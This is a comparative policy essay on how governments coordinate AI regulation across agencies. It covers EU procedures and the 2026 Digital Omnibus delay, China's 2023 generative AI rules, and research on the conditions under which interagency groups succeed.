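In the European Commission, the department in charge of a proposal must consult the Commission's lawyers and the other departments with a legitimate interest in it. This inter-service consultation normally lasts ten working days. Each department can agree, agree with comments, or object, and the lead department may treat silence as agreement. If departments still disagree, the Commission's rules of procedure require the lead department to attach the other departments' views to its proposal. Eisenhower's staff similarly recorded disagreements by printing competing versions of a passage.

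If the departments and lawyers all agree, the commissioners can adopt the text in writing without a meeting. If anyone objects, the commissioners' personal staff generally negotiate, and then the College of commissioners discusses the text. The treaties let the College decide by a simple majority (14 of 27), but it nearly always works by consensus. Like ministers in Britain, all commissioners share responsibility for the result.

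The lead department can gain a lot by shortening the consultation, because other departments can still object but will struggle to explain why in any detail. In February 2025 the Commission gave its departments about a day, over a weekend, to comment on a bill to relax companies' sustainability duties. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, later found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared that bill and two others.

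The AI Act of 2024 added two bodies. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission's technology department, supervises general-purpose models, including frontier models. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings and runs its secretariat but has no vote. The Board can advise the Office about a dangerous model but can't give it orders.

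### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys were due a year later. Companies complained that the technical standards they needed in order to comply were late. In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled one out.

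Governments were already divided. In June, Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the EU's AI rules. On 18 November 2025, France and Germany jointly asked for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The next day, the Commission proposed a longer delay in its Digital Omnibus on AI bill.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was responsible for the bill. Under it, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission decided that standards and other help were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The AI Office alone would supervise many AI systems whose maker had also built the underlying general-purpose model, taking over some work from national authorities.

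The Commission does not normally publish departments' replies to a consultation, so most of what outsiders know about the internal argument comes from leaks and from comparing texts. For example, the omnibus of November 2025 left AI in medical devices in the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. A month later, the Commission published a separate bill on medical devices, a subject that belongs to its health department, which would have moved this AI out of that group. The health department may have wanted more than the technology department would accept, or the two may have agreed to deal with medical devices separately.

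Disagreement outside the Commission was much easier to see. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities published an opinion that supported some simplification but objected to parts of the bill. One part would have let companies stop registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, which would have made it harder for the authorities to check those judgements.

To become law, the bill needed a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Both institutions accepted the delay but replaced the Commission's movable starting point with fixed dates, so the Commission would no longer decide when the rules began. Governments also wanted to keep national control in fields such as policing, border checks and banking.

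Parliament and the Council both added a ban on AI made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, after users of xAI's Grok had made such images on a large scale. The hardest remaining argument was about machinery and other products that have their own safety laws. German industry wanted those laws to apply instead of the AI Act's requirements, while others feared that each industry would then ask for its own exemption. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026.

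The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The institutions probably agreed more because of the approaching date than because of anything an official did. Without an agreement, companies would have had to follow rules that nearly everyone in the negotiations wanted to postpone, so slow negotiations favoured those who wanted to keep the 2024 law unchanged. The AI Board, with its 27 national experts, had no vote on the new law.

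### Party commissions and joint rules in China

In China, the Communist Party, whose leaders rank above the government, makes the main decisions. For subjects that involve several ministries, the Party has long used leading small groups, which bring together senior officials from the Party and the state. A group's only staff is usually an office, often inside one of the ministries, that prepares its papers. In 2018 the Party turned several of the most important groups into permanent commissions.

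Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission's office is also a government regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so the same officials can prepare papers for Xi and fine websites. This gives the CAC influence over other regulators, though it cannot give orders to ministries of the same rank.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who interviewed Chinese energy officials for *Policy Making in China* (1988), found that ministries of equal rank had to bargain until they agreed or someone above them decided. When several Chinese agencies have a stake in a regulation, they often issue it jointly. An agency that has signed a rule will find it harder to claim later that enforcing it is another agency's job.

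On 11 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a race among Chinese companies, the CAC alone published draft rules on generative AI. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, differed a good deal from the draft. Seven agencies issued it in July: the CAC, the state planning commission (the National Development and Reform Commission), the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

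| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public in China | The same, but with an explicit exemption for research and internal use that doesn't serve the public |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
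| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so it does not recur | Stop it, correct the model and report it; no three-month limit |
| Users' real identities | Providers must check them | No such requirement in these rules |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No fines of its own; refers to existing laws |

The draft included requirements that no developer could meet, since nobody can guarantee that a language model's output will always be true. The July text added passages on supporting innovation and sharing computing power. It still required output to respect "core socialist values" and services able to influence public opinion to pass a security assessment.

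The agencies that added their signatures may explain some of the changes to the rules. The CAC mainly controls what people read online, while the planning commission and the science and industry ministries want Chinese companies to grow. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who traced the rules' history in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), thought that pressure from other parts of the government had helped soften them, as had criticism from Chinese academics and companies.

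This is an inference from the texts, the public debate and conversations with people in China, because the agencies publish no minutes. At least one other explanation fits the same evidence. On 28 April 2023, between the two versions, the Party's Politburo called for more attention to developing general AI while guarding against its risks. The CAC could have softened its draft because of that statement alone, and the other agencies might have signed without much argument. Both explanations may be true, since officials who want a change will readily quote the Politburo.

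Responsibility for AI has spread since then. The Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, and the science ministry handles the commission's daily work. When the government published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, to bring AI into industry, health care and public services, it told the planning commission to coordinate it. A general law on AI was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

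The CAC still leads on what AI services may say and do to their users. Together with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator, it issued rules that have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. It also drafted the rules on chatbots that imitate human companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). The planning commission has gained the lead on using AI across the economy but has not taken over the CAC's control of content. A dispute between them would have to go to the Party leadership.

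### Who can force a decision

Burnham and Xi can each end an argument between ministries, though Burnham needs to keep the support of his party in Parliament. No one in the EU can do this. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, can press the College to adopt a proposal, but she cannot make the European Parliament or the member governments accept it. Yet the EU settled its dispute in about eight months, while Britain's has lasted two years. European negotiators had a deadline after which they would all be worse off. British ministers can put off a decision on copyright, and the only thing that happens on a set date is the publication of two documents.

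Dissent is most visible in the EU after the Commission has made its proposal, because member governments take known positions and members of the European Parliament propose amendments and vote in public. Before that, it is nearly as hidden as in Britain. British departments' arguments sometimes come out through parliamentary committees or the press, and a minister can resign and explain why. In China, the public may see only that a word such as "guarantee" has become "improve", and have to guess who asked for the change. That makes it harder to learn from a Chinese compromise, since outsiders can't tell which warnings the government heard and rejected.

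Some of these arrangements would not work elsewhere. In the UK, collective responsibility depends on ministers who lose office together if the government loses Parliament's confidence. American department heads depend on the president alone, and the president does not need their agreement. The AI Board suits the EU because its members represent states that enforce much of the law themselves. China's commissions rely on one party that controls appointments across the government, courts and legislature, and an agency that loses a dispute there has no elected opposition to turn to.

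The smaller procedures depend much less on a country's constitution. An American or British department could treat other agencies' silence as consent after ten days, or be required to attach their objections to its proposal. Several agencies could also sign one set of rules, as they do in China, and publish the draft beside the final text. They would still need someone to appeal to when one of them refused to sign.

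## What comparative research says about success and failure

Copying another government's procedure is worthwhile only if the procedure caused the success there. Several groups of researchers have looked for causes of success by comparing many cases, nearly all American, of agencies working together. The conditions they list overlap a good deal, but the evidence is often thin, and some of the conditions may be results of success as much as causes.

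### Where the lists come from

GAO, the congressional auditor, published its first list of good practices in *Results-Oriented Government* (2005). The current list, in *Government Performance Management* (2023), has eight practices. GAO advises agencies to define shared outcomes, hold people accountable for them, bridge their different cultures, and find and keep leaders. It also advises them to clarify roles, include everyone relevant, share resources and information, and put agreements in writing where appropriate.

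To update the list, GAO's staff read research published between January 2017 and November 2022 and interviewed nine specialists they had found through it. They also interviewed six senior officials who had won a presidential award and led work across agencies. All fifteen then commented on a draft. To find examples, the staff gathered 224 GAO reports that dealt with collaboration and analysed 58 of them closely.

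This method carefully collects expert opinion, but it doesn't test whether the practices work. GAO's auditors had already used earlier versions of the list to judge agencies, so a missing practice could count as a finding in itself. In 2021, for instance, they found that federal work to replace radioactive materials in medicine and industry had no common strategy, and warned that agencies risked working at cross purposes. The warning is reasonable, but the auditors didn't show that this had happened.

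The Project on National Security Reform, supported by Congress, foundations and companies, had more cases and a stronger opinion, and published its report, *Forging a New Shield*, in November 2008. Locher (2009), in *National Security Reform*, told a defence industry meeting that the former officials who guided the project had unanimously declared American security "fundamentally at risk". These officials wrote in a 2009 article in The American Interest, also titled *Forging a New Shield*, that structures more than sixty years old no longer helped leaders form a coherent strategy. The project argued that the government had built strong departments but weak means of combining their work, so the White House had to combine it and was overloaded.

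*Reforms needed for U.S. security* (Korski, 2008) describes a project that prepared 100 case studies of interagency operations since 1947. In Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, civilian agencies sometimes had people to send to joint teams but lacked money to support them in the field. A hundred cases is a large number for this kind of research, but Korski described them as a way to show that the next president would have to reform the government. Researchers with that purpose may notice failures more readily than successes.

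Other specialists wanted less change. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, objected in *National Security Reform* that the project "overstates the case", partly by claiming the world had become much harder to manage than in the Cold War. Most participants in the working group behind the Markle Foundation's *Reforming the Culture of National Security* (2009) wanted officials to share more information and did not recommend dramatic restructuring. When the project closed, a former participant wrote in *Matters Military*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, that the project had brought terms such as "interagency teams" into the debate but that comprehensive reform had not followed.

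Christopher Lamb of the National Defense University, who co-wrote the studies of the Key West task force and the Active Measures Working Group, used research on teams to study the question. In *Interagency National Security Teams*, Orton and Lamb (2011) chose ten variables, drawing mainly on 12 reviews of that research. Three concern the organisation around a team: its purpose, its power and resources, and the support it gets from above. Four concern how the team works: its structure, decision-making, culture and learning. The last three are the team's composition, rewards and leadership.

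Orton and Lamb called their list tentative because researchers disagree about which variables matter most and have rarely studied teams drawn from several government agencies. Some of their claims are still useful. They wrote that a good leader will probably fail in a badly organised system, and that a bad leader will probably succeed in a well-organised one. They also cited a rule of thumb from business that about eight people can solve a complex problem together, 18 can brainstorm, and 1,800 can receive information. Advice that suits one kind of team can harm another. For example, one strong leader may be best for a temporary team, and shared leadership for a permanent one.

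Lamb and Munsing (2011), in *Secret Weapon*, studied American teams that hunted insurgent leaders in Iraq. They applied nine of the ten variables, leaving out composition because they had too little information on it. Special forces led the teams, which included people from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Lamb and Munsing concluded that the teams did much to reduce violence in 2007 and 2008. More troops, new commanders and payments to tribal leaders arrived in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the teams contributed.

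Two earlier government studies of joint work in Iraq produced quite different lists of success factors. The CIA's list had three, including working in a single space, and a military centre's had seven, including commanders with a special forces background. The studies looked at different groups, but the contrast also suggests that such lists depend on whom the researchers ask.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) compares legal tools for a related problem, in which the law gives several agencies parts of the same job. The mildest allows an agency to consult another. Stronger versions require it to consult, to respond publicly to the advice, or to follow the advice unless doing so would conflict with its legal duties. The strongest gives the other agency a veto. Agencies can also sign agreements or write rules together, and the president can supervise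 them.

Freeman and Rossi matched the tools to problems. A signed agreement is quick and flexible, but courts generally can't enforce it, so it suits agencies that already want to cooperate. Joint rules are harder to undo and give companies more certainty. Required consultation helps when an agency has become too used to its own point of view. When agencies are in serious conflict, someone outside usually has to push them. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, based a set of recommendations on Freeman and Rossi's study.

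Their best comparison concerns permits for power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate the agencies involved. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but companies still had to go from one agency to another. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead on federal land to the departments that managed most of it, set timetables and required a single set of records. A White House office took part in the negotiations.

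The comparison is useful because the task and most of the agencies stayed the same. But several things changed at once, and Freeman and Rossi give no figures for how quickly companies got permits afterwards. Freeman had also worked in the White House on some of the initiatives they discuss.

### Studying the winners

Much of this research starts with groups that people already admire. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2014) chose four groups that already met GAO's practices, then asked what had made them successful. Lamb's best-known cases were all celebrated by the people who had worked in them, and those people supplied much of the evidence.

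An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 interagency groups start work and 20 succeed. A researcher visits the 20 and finds that 18 of them had a clear mandate. That looks impressive until somebody checks the other 80 and finds that 72 of them had one too. The success rates are then

The share is 20 per cent both with a clear mandate (18 of 90) and without one (2 of 10).

The mandate made no difference, which researchers could discover only by studying both successful and failed groups.

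Comparisons of similar agencies under different arrangements are more convincing. Examples include the power line agreements and the contrast between the Ungroup and the larger official committee that Arnold Kanter also chaired. Such comparisons are rare and can't rule out every other explanation, but they at least include an arrangement that worked badly.

### A mandate and backing from the top

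Nearly every list of success factors includes a clear purpose. Lamb and Munsing found that members of the Iraq teams tended to pursue their own agencies' objectives when they lost sight of the common one. In Mosul, agencies pulled back their support for a joint task force once it had largely ended the violence and its purpose seemed less urgent.

But a purpose doesn't have to come from a formal mandate. The Iraq teams seldom had one, and their commander avoided written agreements because he thought agencies would commit in writing to much less than they were willing to do. Most joint policymaking by American agencies starts voluntarily, without an instruction from Congress or the president, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Congress did give a clear instruction on power lines in 2005, but little happened. Shah (2018) also warned in *Congress's Agency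 Coordination* that writing coordination into law can blur agencies' accountability to the president.

Success may also make a group's purpose clearer. The Key West task force began with the simple aim of intercepting drugs, and its staff worked out over many years what that required of them each day.

The evidence for support from senior leaders is stronger. Lamb and Munsing cite a Naval Postgraduate School study that found that access to the most senior decision-makers mattered most to the Iraq teams, because it let them bypass reluctant middle managers. Money also helps. Thomas Pickering, who led the American team behind Plan Colombia, an effort against the cocaine trade, thought that $1.6 billion from Congress removed much of the usual friction between agencies.

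Senior officials also like to be associated with success, so some of their support may come after the results. But in Iraq, the commander had to lobby other agencies for help before the teams' best years, which makes support look more like a cause of success. Support alone isn't enough, as President Clinton's group on biological weapons found when agencies kept resisting a policy he favoured. It can also let a bad plan escape review, as with Reagan's arms sales to Iran.

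### Who attends, and for how long

GAO recommends sending people who can make decisions for their agencies. The Ungroup had such people, while Reagan's arms control committees often did not. But the Iraq teams succeeded without much of this authority. Team leaders could not give orders to civilians from other agencies ("It was ask, not task," one participant recalled), and some members had instructions to listen only to their own agency heads. The commander partly made up for this by adding senior officials from those agencies to his staff who could call their directors.

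Lamb and Munsing noticed that members cooperated more willingly as their teams became more successful. A department may likewise give its representative more freedom once a group has made a few decisions that the department likes. Departments therefore probably gave successful groups some of the authority that researchers find in them because of the groups' earlier work.

Stable membership has the same problem, because people tend to leave groups that achieve nothing. Freeman and Rossi describe officials from several agencies who had met regularly for lunch for twenty-five years to discuss regulation, and attribute the group's success partly to its long life. But if the lunches hadn't been useful, the group would have stopped meeting long before researchers learned of it.

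Some stability is still useful, because new members take time to become productive and GAO warns that frequent changes of leader weaken joint work. But members who stay together too long may stop challenging one another or wear themselves out. Replacing a few people at a time is a sensible compromise.

### Facts, deadlines and appeals

The best example of shared facts in this research comes from car regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency limits cars' emissions, and a highway safety agency sets standards for how much fuel they use. After working largely separately for decades, the two agencies wrote a joint rule in 2010. Their technical staff pooled data and examined each other's methods for estimating costs and benefits. The highway agency changed several parts of its model because of the other agency's research, but each agency kept its own model, so they could correct each other's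 mistakes without relying on a single set of calculations.

Agencies that get on well find it easier to share data, so some of this openness may result from good relations. Agreeing on the facts also doesn't settle disputes over aims, as the agencies preparing for SALT found.

Neither GAO's eight practices nor Lamb's ten variables include a deadline, even though deadlines had a large effect on the European Union's AI rules and on American export licences. The European deadline is fairly good evidence of this effect because legislators set it in 2024, before the dispute over the delay began, so it can't have resulted from the agreement. Still, the Ungroup and the Key West task force worked without a fixed timetable, and a very short deadline can silence useful objections.

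A route for appeal matters most when agencies refuse to cooperate. Freeman and Rossi concluded that such disputes need a settlement procedure or a strong central decision-maker. They pointed to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to bring the banking and market regulators together. Appeals need not overload senior officials, since few disputes over American export licences go beyond the first committee. But a president or prime minister who receives an appeal may decline to choose, as Reagan sometimes did.

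### The case for rival agencies

The political scientist Martin Landau challenged part of the assumption made so far, that agencies should reach one position, in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Engineers give an aircraft duplicate systems because any one of them can fail. Landau argued that governments should also accept some duplication, because when only one agency does a job, nobody else can catch its mistakes.

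Suppose each of two testers misses a dangerous ability in one model out of ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.

The calculation depends heavily on the testers' misses being independent. If half of each tester's misses have a common cause, such as a developer giving both the same incomplete access, both will miss the danger at least 5 per cent of the time. Two agencies that use the same benchmark, or wait to see what the other says, therefore provide much less protection than two independent ones.

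A rival agency can also expose errors that a unified body would hide. The CIA, for example, exposed errors in the Pentagon's claims about the SS-9 missile. Freeman and Rossi add that a company must persuade more people if several regulators oversee it. They cite Richard Posner, a judge who opposed centralising American intelligence after September 2001 and wanted competing agencies.

Merging agencies may not end their disputes. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed parts of more than forty agencies, but arguments over drug investigations continued, and GAO warned that agencies might duplicate each other's work and endanger officers.

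There are real costs to rivalry. Each agency can assume that another will deal with a problem, and a company can look for the most sympathetic regulator. Large banks seem to have done this after 2008, when they appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve against a stricter agency. Duplicate vetoes are a particular danger. If five agencies each wrongly object to one harmless model in ten, their mistakes are unrelated, and any of them can stop a release, the chance of a needless delay is

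1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

It therefore makes sense to have several agencies test a model but let very few of them block it. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, expected that governments would always have to choose between combining decisions and dividing them. Testing and deciding are separate jobs, so a government can choose differently for each.

### When to pass a disagreement upward

Research on teams distinguishes arguments about the work from personal quarrels. Orton and Lamb report that disagreements about goals, procedures and choices can lead to better decisions, while anger between members leads to worse ones. They also cite the failed US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, a standard example of advisers not pressing their doubts. A committee should not try to remove every disagreement before it reports.

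An unresolved disagreement should go to the decision-maker if it could change the decision. This matters most when a mistake would be hard to reverse, or when agencies agree on the facts but weigh the harms differently. Officials can settle differences over wording and most disputes about small, easily changed decisions themselves.

In the invented case of the model that finds software flaws, suppose the cyber defence agency puts the chance of a serious attack at 20 per cent and the commerce ministry puts it at 2 per cent. A committee that wants unanimity might write 11 per cent, a figure nobody believes. It would be much better to report both figures and explain the gap. If one agency assumes that hospitals take three months to install a fix and the other assumes two weeks, someone can phone a few hospitals to check. If their answers don't settle it, the minister at least knows which assumption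 the decision depends on.

The options paper should also say what would change each side's mind. Dissent can leak, and a long list of minor reservations will obscure the important one, so each agency should have to choose the objections it most wants the minister to read. Once the minister decides, the agencies should carry out the decision, but the record of the dissent should be kept in case the losing side turns out to be right.

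### The cases against the conditions

The table scores the main cases on the seven conditions. "Partly" means a condition was present only for some members, matters or periods, and "unclear" means the public record doesn't show whether it was present. The scores are rough judgements made knowing how each case ended, so they may overstate how orderly the successful cases were. Every case that usually produced agreement or joint action had some backing from the top, and the two clearest deadlocks had none. A route for appeal distinguished the successful cases from the deadlocks less clearly, since British ministers had one and still have no policy on copyright.

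| Case | Clear mandate | Backing from the top | Members can commit | Shared facts | Deadline | Stable membership | Route for appeal | Agreement or joint action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Principals, 1958–60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Sometimes |
| Verification Panel, 1969–72 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | More on facts than on policy |
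| Reagan's arms control committees, 1981–84 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| The Ungroup, 1989–91 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| US export licence committees | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Usually |
| US model testing under the June 2026 order | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Framework reportedly finished but unpublished |
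| Super Intelligence Force | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Yes | Partly | Yes | Too early to judge |
| Active Measures Working Group | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear | Usually |
| Key West task force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Usually |
| National Counterterrorism Center | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | Sometimes |
| Iraq target teams | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Usually |
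| British policy on copyright and AI | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Not yet |
| EU delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
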